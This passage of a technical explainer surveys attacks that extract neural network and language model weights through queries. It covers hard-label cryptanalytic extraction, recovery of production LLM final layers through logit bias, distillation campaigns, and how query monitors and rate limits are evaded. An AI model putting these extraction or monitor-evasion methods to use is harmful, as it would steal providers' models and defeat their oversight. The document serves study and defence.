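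A year later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, Eurocrypt) presented an attack whose queries and computing time both grow only polynomially with the network's size. It also works with any number of classes. To find a neuron's sign, the attack compares how far the decision boundary runs before its next bend on each side of the neuron's activation boundary. The bend tends to come sooner on the side where the neuron is active, because an active neuron passes changes on to later layers, where they can switch other neurons.

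Their main test used an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden neurons in four layers, and 935,370 weights. They recovered each layer's weights up to sign, usually to 18 or more binary digits, and then found the signs of all 832 neurons, after repeating the sign test for 13 of them. But their program calculated the tilt of the decision boundary from the model's own weights instead of measuring it with label queries, and they assumed the attacker already knew all the earlier layers exactly. The running time also left out matching bends to neurons, which the researchers expected to take weeks without further improvements. The test supports the individual steps but doesn't establish how many queries a complete attack would need.

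### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial bound holds only if the attacker can find bends for every neuron without too many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this condition often fails in deep networks because some neurons are active or inactive on almost every input. They trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and recorded how often each neuron was active on random inputs. Among the neurons that switched least often, the switching rate fell exponentially with depth. The number of intersection points that the 2025 attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often the neuron switched. An attacker with a budget of a million queries is therefore unlikely to find the activation boundary of a neuron that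 leaves its usual state on fewer than one random input in a million.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing to the output. A neuron that is always active contributes to every answer, so leaving it out makes the calculations for the next layer start from wrong values. Ito and colleagues tested this by omitting one such neuron from the ninth layer and trying to recover the tenth. Collecting more intersection points reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

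They also found a way to handle neurons that are always active. The ReLU of such a neuron never changes anything, so the neuron adds a linear term to the inputs of the next layer. The attacker can recover that term from the bends made by neurons in the next layer. If there are several always-active neurons, this gives their combined effect but not their separate weights. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 always-active neurons in the fourth layer, the method recovered the combined effect with a largest angular error of about 10^-8.

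The resulting copy is wrong only if one of these neurons departs from its usual state. Suppose n neurons are almost always active and m are almost always inactive, and each departs from that state with probability at most p. The copy is then correct with probability at least

1 − (n + m)p.

With 100 such neurons and p equal to one in a billion, it is wrong on at most one input in ten million.

Whether label-only extraction takes polynomial or exponential effort therefore depends on δ, the fraction of inputs on which the definition of functional equivalence allows the copy to be wrong. A single neuron that rarely switches can require an enormous number of queries if δ has to be zero, but if δ can be one in ten million, an attacker can ignore the rare switches of all 100 neurons in the example. Neurons that hardly ever switch therefore give an owner almost no protection against a working copy.

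The exponential growth was measured on particular networks with random inputs. It isn't a general theorem about trained networks, and it doesn't rule out a better way of finding the missing bends. The formula for the copy's accuracy isn't general either, because it applies only to the kind of input used to measure p. A neuron that is almost always active on random noise might often be inactive on photographs, and the copy would then be less accurate on photographs than the formula predicts.

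Ito and colleagues add that "both our attack and the original attack are entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can find intersection points without error. Real computers round numbers, and the rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. The researchers leave open whether anyone could extract such networks reliably under realistic conditions.

### Running every stage from labels

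Ito and the same two colleagues gave a partial answer in September 2026. They ran every stage of the attack using only labels, on four trained networks with 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They recovered all the neurons except those active on at most one per cent of random inputs. The recovered weight vectors of the hidden neurons, scaled to length one, were within 0.00001 of the true ones.

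The copies chose the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise. These figures don't show how well the copies would classify pictures of digits or clothing, as the originals were trained to do. The researchers also found no always-active neurons in these small networks, so the experiment didn't test the main obstacle they had described in 2025.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had recently added their own complete label-only demonstration to their paper, but Ito and colleagues advise readers to interpret the demonstration with care. It used an untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its designers chose weights at right angles to one another and adjusted the biases so that each neuron was active about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

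The difficulty of recovering signs was a second threat to the polynomial bound. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, the sign test from 2025 gave the right answer at only 52 to 57 per cent of intersection points. Even combined with another method, it got 43 of the 512 signs wrong. An attacker wouldn't know which ones were wrong, and might have to try 2^52 combinations to correct them. The paper's new method uses the tilt of the boundary on each side of a bend and, in the same combination, found all 512 signs. It also found all 320 in a second network. But the attacker in these tests already had the earlier layers and the current layer's weights up to sign.

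Ito and colleagues use the tilt in a similar way and reuse intersection points that the attack has already collected, so finding the signs takes no further queries. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, their method got 506 of 510 signs right with 50 points per neuron, and a further check corrected the other four. The 2025 test got 337 right from the same points.

The remaining work is collecting the points and matching them to neurons. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the matching much faster in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. Recovering the second layer of a network with 64 inputs took 4.2 hours, compared with an estimated 1,479 hours for the 2025 method. Their method reduces computing time but not the number of queries, so a query budget is just as restrictive as before.

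The table shows experiments that used only labels for the stage in question.

| Experiment | Network | What the attacker recovered | Queries | Time at 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 | First layer, up to sign | 20.7 million | 239 days |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Same network | Second layer, up to sign | 1.8 billion | 58 years |
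| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Same network | 26 of 64 neurons in the third layer, up to sign | 4.9 billion | 154 years |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 66 years |
| Tang and colleagues | 64 inputs, hidden layers of 96, 96, 96 and 32 | Signs only | 439 million | 14 years |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | Whole network, except rarely active neurons | 5.3 billion | 169 years |
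| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | Whole network, except rarely active neurons | 106 billion | 3,350 years |

The last two rows are for networks trained on digits, and those trained on clothing took almost exactly as many queries. The table leaves out an experiment by Chen, Tang and colleagues on the larger classifier with 3,072 inputs. They report only 7.2 million queries for each of its first two layers, but their program found the intersection points by reading slopes from inside the model. The figure therefore excludes many of the queries a real attacker would need.

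The attacker uses most of the queries to measure how the boundary tilts. At each bend, the attacker needs the tilt on both sides, in the direction of every input, and each of these measurements is a search like the one-dimensional example. For the second layer of the network with 64 inputs, the attack collected about 300,000 intersection points, using some 6,000 queries for each. That is about 47 queries for each of the 128 measurements at a bend, close to the 53 in the example. The attack on the networks with 784 inputs used about 266,000 queries per point. It collected 20,000 points for four hidden layers and 400,000 for six, which is why it used 20 times as many queries for two more layers. The researchers chose those numbers of points, so this one comparison can't show whether the number of queries needed grows exponentially with depth.

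Hiding the scores raises the number of queries needed, and LeNet-5 allows a fairly direct comparison. An earlier attack that needs exact scores recovered the same two layers with 164 million queries. The label-only attack needed about 13 times as many, but its largest error in any weight was smaller, at 2^-36 compared with 2^-27. For fully connected networks, the nearest comparison is the score-based attack described earlier, which used 592 million queries on eight hidden layers of 16 neurons before failing at the seventh. The label-only attack on six such layers used 178 times as many and finished. By the counting argument, replacing a 64-bit number with one of ten labels raises the minimum number of queries about 19-fold.

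These increases matter to an attacker who is limited to 60 queries a minute, but they come from particular programs and aren't lower bounds. For the network with four hidden layers, the counting minimum is about 260,000 queries even if every weight is 64 random bits, and the attack used about 20,000 times that many. Ito and colleagues identify collecting intersection points as the step to make more efficient, so the figures in the table could fall.

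*Extraction meets Distillation*, an October 2026 paper by Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, doesn't test a label-only attacker. Their method recovers the directions of neurons' weights and then uses the original's labels to complete the copy. The first part of their program reads slopes, the outputs of hidden neurons and even the true weights, and they describe the result as assisted extraction. Their copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 per cent of inputs. Copies of two small artificial networks agreed on about 99 per cent or more, but when the researchers stopped the sign search from reading the true weights, it found less accurate signs even though agreement remained high. They conclude that matching labels is not evidence that a copy has the right weights.

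### How precise the points have to be

Any attack that runs on a real computer uses approximate points, and the experiments show that these can be enough. They must be very accurate, though, because errors grow from layer to layer. In the network with 64 inputs, the largest error in a recovered weight was 2^-44 in the first layer, 2^-41 in the second and 2^-36 in the third, which is about 290 times the error in the first.

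Biswas and colleagues prove a bound that explains why no single number of digits is enough for every network. Let e be the total error in the attacker's measurements for one neuron, including errors inherited from earlier layers. Let s measure how firmly the collected points fix the direction of the neuron's weights. It is close to zero when the points all give nearly the same information. If θ is the angle between the recovered direction and the true one, then

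sin θ ≤ 2e / s.

With e at one millionth and s at 0.01, the recovered direction is within about a hundredth of a degree of the true one. If s is a thousand times smaller, the same measurements guarantee only that it is within about 11.5 degrees, and if s is 5,000 times smaller, they guarantee nothing. So the precision an attacker needs depends on the network, the variety of the points and the tolerance ε for the finished copy. The bound only limits how wrong a recovered direction can be. Extraction may still succeed when the errors are larger, so an owner can't rely on the bound to prevent it.

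Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues observe that calculating with k times as many digits makes rounding errors exponentially smaller and slows the arithmetic only by a factor of about k². But this works only if the network itself runs at the higher precision, as they assume. If a provider's network calculates with 16-bit numbers, its rounding shifts the points at which the labels change, however many digits an attacker uses in their own calculations.

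Limits on the inputs affect the search more directly. A pixel in an ordinary digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a search along one pixel ends after about eight queries, with the boundary somewhere in a gap one unit wide. If the small network accepted only whole numbers, its labels would be "no" at 2 and "yes" at 3, and a customer couldn't tell where between them the change occurs. The attacker would also have less to recover, since a copy would need to match only on whole-number inputs, and many slightly different boundaries would give the same labels on those inputs.

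Restricting pixels to whole numbers may not prevent extraction. An image has hundreds of pixels or more, so a vast number of permitted images lie near any stretch of the boundary, and the calculation for one pixel doesn't show how much an attacker could learn from them together. The attacks by Chen, Dong and colleagues, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, and Ito and colleagues all assume that every input can be any real number, so their results provide no evidence about whether an attack using whole-number images would work or how many queries it would need. As with rounded scores, an owner would need to test the restriction against an attacker who had planned for it.

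Text inputs fit these assumptions even less well. A customer of a language model chooses tokens from a fixed list and can't submit an input halfway between two of them. The model converts each token into a set of numbers, but an ordinary customer can't set those numbers directly. The one-dimensional search needs a midpoint at every step, so its figure of about one query per binary digit doesn't apply to text. The label-only experiments in the table all targeted image classifiers with numerical inputs, so their query counts can't be used to estimate how many queries a model that accepts only tokens would require.

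## What can be recovered from a large language model's API?

Researchers have recovered the last layer of some commercial large language models through their APIs, but nobody has published a way to recover the rest. Customers send the model tokens from a fixed list, called its vocabulary, and get back text generated partly at random, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. The model also has billions of weights, while the networks in the weight-recovery experiments described so far had at most about 1.2 million.

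### Why the earlier attacks don't carry over

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, list five reasons why attacks on ReLU networks fail on commercial language models: the models take discrete inputs, are enormous, use activation functions other than ReLU, return answers of limited precision, and contain components such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the text.

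Later work has removed some of these obstacles, but only for attackers who can query a single transformer block directly, as in *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026).

Collecting enough text to determine a model's weights is less of an obstacle than working back from the text to the weights, which nobody knows how to do. For a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token of output carries at most about 17 bits. By the counting argument, recovering the weights would take at least 66 billion tokens of text if they were random. A customer who sends 60 queries a minute and gets 1,000 tokens per answer could collect that much in just over two years. Trained weights aren't random, so the true minimum may be far lower.

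### A long list of scores from a short list of numbers

Just before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The width is usually a few thousand and the vocabulary often around 100,000 tokens, so the hidden state determines a much longer list of logits.

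Here is a final layer with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The last two columns show the scores for two prompts, whose hidden states are (3, 1) and (1, 2).

| Token | Weights | Scores for (3, 1) | Scores for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| bird | 2, 3 | 9 | 8 |

For every prompt, the score for "fish" is the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", and the score for "bird" is twice the "cat" score plus three times the "dog" score. A third prompt with the hidden state (4, 3) gives 4, 3, 7 and 17, which is the sum of the two columns of scores. Every later answer is also some combination of those two columns, so a customer who sees only scores can work out that the width is 2.

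The customer also learns most of the final layer. The two columns of scores, placed side by side, are a possible final layer, because they would produce the same scores if the two hidden states were (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores therefore determine the weights only up to a reversible mixing of the columns, which leaves h² unknown numbers in a model of width h. Carlini and colleagues prove that no number of queries can completely remove this uncertainty in a standard transformer, because different weights in the earlier layers could compensate for a change to the final layer.

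The same reasoning works with probabilities, although they give only the differences between scores. Rounding makes the result slightly less exact. When Carlini and colleagues tested the method on open models whose full scores they could read, they found the width of LLaMA 65B, 8,192, to within two. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768, because the scores varied too little in the other 11 directions to detect at the model's usual precision. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so LLaMA 65B's final layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

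### What two teams recovered in 2024

Commercial APIs didn't return the score of every token. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Customers use this feature, called logit bias, to block unwanted words or steer the text. They could also use it to move any token into the top five and see its log-probability, and so assemble the full list over many queries.

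Finding a width of a few thousand took up to millions of queries because the API revealed only about four scores per query. An attacker needs slightly more answers than the width, each with slightly more scores than the width. For a width of 2,048, that is over four million scores.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the width they found was correct for all five.

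| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

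"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the final layer only for ada and babbage, with fewer than 20 million and 40 million queries respectively. At 60 queries a minute, 40 million would take 463 days. After allowing for the unavoidable mixing of columns, the typical error in a weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In tests on open models, a layer of random weights differed from the true one by about 0.02. The researchers didn't extract the final layers of the other three models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the collected data.

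Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) reported the same weakness in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They found from nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities that the width of gpt-3.5-turbo was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and a few hundred corrupted answers would have raised the estimate. They then guessed from this width that the model used about seven billion weights at a time. Both guesses are shaky, because OpenAI didn't always use powers of two (the width of babbage-002 is 1,536).

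Neither team thought the immediate harm was great. Carlini and colleagues saw no practical consequences of knowing the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers could leave their APIs as they were, and pointed out that customers could use the same method to check whether a provider had quietly changed its model, since even a small change to the final layer alters which lists of scores the model can produce.

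### How the APIs changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, which describes the changes only as making the attack harder or more expensive. Among other defences, the paper recommends forbidding customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, because the attack is ten times cheaper with both.

An attacker who can set logit bias but can't see log-probabilities can still infer scores by observing which token ranks highest. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 queries per score with this method, compared with 0.25 when they could see log-probabilities. They also calculated that any method limited to logit bias would need at least about half as many queries as theirs. Lower bounds rarely come this close to a working attack, but this one applies only to reading scores through logit bias, not to other ways an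 attacker might learn about the weights.

The first attacker also bears most of the expense. Finlayson and colleagues considered a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000. Getting a full list of scores takes at least 20,000 queries at first, but only about 800 once an attacker knows the space in which the scores lie, because a few thousand scores then determine the rest. The first attacker can publish a description of this space for others to use.

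Removing logit bias altogether would work better, though honest customers would lose a useful feature. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists of scores without logit bias. A provider could also train a model whose final layer doesn't have this bottleneck, or add small random numbers that make an existing model look wider than it is.

More recent APIs often return no probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Google's Vertex AI service would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. But when J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why the feature had stopped working, the reply was that this was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using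 OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the log-probability and logit-bias settings as ignored.

Whether OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities has varied by model. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer noted that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered them since o1-preview. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, others found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did return some when reasoning was switched off, though requests for several alternative tokens often failed. These are users' tests and may not reflect a settled policy.

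When an API hides its token probabilities, a customer can still estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token comes next. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test with up to 16 samples per prompt, in which the order of the estimated probabilities closely matched the true order. That was enough for the paper's purpose of finding out whether one model derived from another. Recovering a final layer this way would be very slow, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears only once in a million samples on average, and most tokens in a large vocabulary are unlikely to follow any given prompt.

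### Ellipses and rankings

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) studies how much further an attacker could narrow down the final layer. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before that layer. In the example with a width of 2, this would put every hidden state on a circle, and the final layer would stretch the circle into an ellipse. An attacker who finds the ellipse knows how the layer stretches the hidden states, but not how it rotates them. This knowledge roughly halves the number of unknown values.

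But determining an ellipse in thousands of dimensions takes many points. For babbage-002, an attacker would need about 1.2 million lists of scores, which would cost $1,056 at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. For a model of width 8,192 priced like GPT-4 Turbo, the attacker would need 34 million lists, costing over $16 million. The attacker would then have to fit the ellipse, which Finlayson and colleagues estimate would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-weight model. They warn that this estimate is only a rough guide. They timed the calculation only up to a width of 256, and the time grows with the sixth power of the width, so going from 256 to 8,192 multiplies it by about a billion.

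A language model's width is the nearest thing it has to a security parameter, but it is a weak one. Doubling the width makes the queries cost about eight times as much and the calculation take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues concede that the difficulty is "only polynomial, far from a cryptographic security guarantee", and they can't rule out a faster method.

A provider might instead show only the order of the tokens, without their scores. In the four-token example, the score for "fish" is always a weighted average of the other three (half of "cat" plus a quarter each of "dog" and "bird"), so "fish" can never come first or last, which rules out 12 of the 24 possible orders. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) shows that complete rankings from many prompts approximately reveal the final layer, up to the usual mixing. The proof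 assumes that the hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the scores of all tokens vary equally. Neither assumption is exactly true of real models, but the method still worked fairly well on real text with Pythia 70M, a small open model.

Providers can prevent this by ranking only the top tokens. With Pythia 70M, an attacker who saw fewer than about 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens in order approximated the final layer less well than the final layer of a sister model trained on similar data did. Lists of five or twenty tokens are far below that threshold. Finlayson and colleagues also prove that finding a layer that exactly fits a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for an attacker who has every possible ranking. Their theorem is about computation in the worst case, so it doesn't set a minimum number of queries or guarantee that the layer of a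 typical trained model is hard to find.

### Learning to predict without finding the weights

An attacker who sees only text may still be able to copy a model's behaviour, and this has been proved for some simplified language models. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens. For each point where a sequence can be divided, they imagine a table with a column for every possible beginning and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if, in every such table, all the columns are linear combinations of at most S of them. S numbers are then enough to summarize everything in a beginning that affects what follows.

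A model might generate strings of 20 zeros and ones with no memory except whether it is in state A or state B. When the strings are split in the middle, the model's table has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, but its rank is at most 2. More generally, the table of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among S hidden states, has a rank of at most S.

In what Liu and Moitra call a conditional query, the attacker supplies the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation, without needing probabilities or logit bias. They prove that an attacker can use these queries to learn any model of rank S, with the number of queries and the computing time growing polynomially in S, T, the vocabulary size and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy assigns every event a probability within η of the original's. If η is 0.01, for instance, the chance that a text contains a given word would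 differ by at most one percentage point. An earlier theorem covered only some low-rank models. Choosing the beginnings matters because learning from random samples alone is believed to be intractable even for hidden Markov models.

Liu and Moitra don't state the exponents in the polynomial, so a provider can't derive a query limit from the theorem. The attacker also doesn't obtain any weights. The copy consists of a small set of reference beginnings and rules for combining their continuations, and it has to solve a series of optimization problems each time it generates a text. It works this way whether the original was a hidden Markov model or a low-rank transformer.

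Real language models seem to have a related structure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes tables of this kind for a range of open models, with logits in place of probabilities and up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. Tables of much lower rank approximated them well, and the approximation was about as good for large tables as for small ones. The narrow final layer doesn't explain this, because it restricts only the next token, while the pattern extended over longer sequences.

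In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the same researchers prove that an attacker can efficiently learn models that approximately have this structure. The attacker must be able to get the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary after any chosen text, and the approximation error must shrink as 1/d^C, where d is the permitted rank and C is some large constant. In OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, the researchers measured an error that shrank roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about a thousand times as high. The theorem therefore doesn't cover OLMo2-1b. Where it does apply, the attacker again obtains a model that predicts the original's outputs but doesn't recover the original's weights.

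Theoretical work on recovering the weights themselves has begun. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines when queries can determine the weights of attention layers, in a simplified setting that the paper describes as having no immediate implications.

### What the absence of a full extraction means

As of December 2026, no published work has recovered the full weights of a production language model through queries alone. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond the final layer, because the layers before it are nonlinear. Later work has clarified how much of the final layer an attacker can learn, but hasn't reached the layer before it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) divides attacks into those that copy a model's functionality, extract its training data or target its prompts,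 and has no separate category for recovering its weights.

This is reasonable evidence that a customer can't extract a model's full weights with today's published methods, but much weaker evidence that extraction needs an enormous number of queries. Researchers had described the bottleneck in the final layer by 2018, but the two teams that used it against commercial APIs didn't publish until 2024. One of them recovered a layer for $4. Until that year, nobody had taken any precise information about a deployed transformer's weights, and an owner could have wrongly concluded that the weights were secure.

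Researchers have also documented far fewer failed attempts to extract language model weights than to break AES. Anyone can study the complete cipher, but Carlini and colleagues needed OpenAI's permission to attack its models and received it for five. Researchers can experiment freely on open language models and check recovered weights against the true ones, but the published attacks on these models also recover no more than the final layer or require access inside the network. An attacker who had extracted more from a commercial model might have good reason not to publish.

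## Can a provider hold an attacker to a query budget?

A query bound protects a model only if the provider can stop an attacker from exceeding it. In *Privacy*, notes from an MIT lecture, Ozer and Yun (2026) call the reconstruction of a learnable model "inevitable given infinite queries". They ask instead whether stealing a model takes much less data than training one from scratch.

*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while keeping control over who uses them, includes a theorem that puts a cap on the number of answers. Suppose an attacker collects N answers to random inputs. An owner who wants to resist extraction must then keep N below

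c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error that a successful copy may have, δ is a probability of failure and c is a constant. Halving ε quadruples the cap, so an owner who objects only to very accurate copies can give out many more answers. But staying under the cap doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker who chooses inputs well may need far fewer answers than one who gets random examples. The owner also has to find a way to enforce it.

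### From a rate limit to a total

Most providers limit the rate of queries, not the total. The largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020 took about three million (2^21.5) queries. If an API allowed 1,000 queries a minute, one account could make them all in about two days, and ten accounts in five hours. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2024) list a daily limit among existing defences, with the comment that it makes stealing "more time consuming".

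A provider could try to set a rate limit low enough to keep the total number of queries small. To keep one account below a million queries a year, the limit would have to be less than two a minute. To hold an attacker with ten accounts to the same total, the provider would have to limit each account to about one query every five minutes, which few paying customers would accept.

The users of a cipher can enforce a limit because they can count everything they encrypt under a key. Two computers sharing a TLS key don't need to know who is listening or whether eavesdroppers have pooled their recordings, since nobody can have seen more than the computers sent. A model's owner could also count every answer the model has ever given and stop at a fixed total, but honest customers would soon use it up. For example, 100,000 customers sending 30 queries each per day would make three million queries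 a day. The provider therefore has to count separately for each customer, but it sees only accounts. One attacker may control many accounts, and several attackers may share their answers.

A provider also cannot easily reset the query count by retraining the model, the way two computers can by changing a TLS key. And retraining comes too late if the attacker already has enough answers to extract the weights, because a retired model's weights still work.

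### How many queries distillers have made

The best public evidence of how many queries a determined customer can make comes from distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so even a lifetime limit of 1,000 would not have stopped the average account.

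Banning accounts had a limited effect, because new ones took their place. Anthropic says that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on the types of account these networks exploited most often, including those for education, security research and startups. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's collection campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

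In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account. The US agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024.

Chinese officials had already responded to similar complaints at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The figures for particular companies come from their accusers, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. But the practice is well documented. Reuters reviewed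 more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, and found researchers openly describing how they trained models on the answers of American models.

These campaigns copied models' behaviour rather than their weights. In one project that Reuters describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The resulting model had an adjusted version of Alibaba's weights and none of o1's. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities.

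The volumes still matter for weight recovery because they show what a budget would have to prevent. Sixteen million exchanges is more than five times the number of queries in the 2020 attack, although a customer who can only exchange text with a model can't carry out that attack. For a language model with 70 billion random 16-bit weights, the counting argument gives a minimum of 66 billion tokens. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, the three companies collected about a quarter of that. A shortage of text would not delay a well-funded attacker for long, but nobody yet knows how to recover the weights from the text.

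### Watching what customers ask

Because attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, some defences look for suspicious queries instead of only counting them. Attacks that recover weights are often easy to recognize because they send queries that an ordinary customer has no reason to send. A label-only attack sends dozens of inputs that close in on a single point, and the attack on deep digit classifiers used pixel values between −1,000 and 1,000.

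PRADA, a monitor discussed in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), records each user's queries. It relies on honest queries being spread out in a consistent, bell-shaped pattern, and on attackers mixing natural inputs with artificial ones that lie unusually close together. It therefore works poorly against attacks that use only natural inputs. *MISLEADER* (2025) similarly criticises most existing defences for assuming that attackers' inputs differ from those the model was built for. This assumption has become less reliable because developers now train models on such varied data. It seems especially weak for a general-purpose language model, whose honest customers ask about almost anything.

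Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend such monitoring, and want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. The agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly to make them less useful for training.

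A monitor will also flag some honest customers. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and that the monitor flags 99 per cent of these and one per cent of the rest. It will flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. If the provider then alters the answers to everyone flagged, about ten in eleven of those affected will be honest, and they may not know that their answers are worse. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging an account would protect more honest customers but let more distillers through. Hooda and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove limits on this trade-off for a general class of monitors that track queries, though they don't study extraction specifically.

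### What a monitor can and can't guarantee

Karchmer asked in 2023 whether a monitor could be proven secure. His definition covers defences that try to detect extraction by examining the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from reverse-engineering the model. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a monitor that never blocks anyone is complete and one that blocks everyone is sound.

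Some functions are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen inputs, and Karchmer shows how a defence could use this to achieve both properties. If honest clients' inputs follow a known distribution, the monitor can cut off anyone whose queries don't look like random draws from it. An attacker must therefore send queries that look random to keep access. If they really are random, the attacker can't learn the function efficiently from the answers.

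A standard example is parity with noise. It is the odd-or-even function described earlier, computed on a secret selection from n bits, except that each answer has a small probability of being wrong. Simple elimination fails because of these errors, and the best method that Ozer and Yun cite for random examples takes about 2^(n/log n) steps. For 1,024 bits that is roughly 2^102, ignoring constants. An attacker who can choose inputs needs only slightly more than n queries. Comparing the answers for two inputs that differ in one bit shows whether that bit is in the selection, but a monitor could easily notice such pairs.

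However, the proof of security has a weakness, because queries can look random without being random. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed that a learner can sometimes exploit this. Their original aim was to protect researchers. For example, a drug company might want an outside laboratory to test compounds without discovering the company's theory or being able to sell the results to a competitor. In covert learning, the laboratory sees every query and answer, but only the company can use them.

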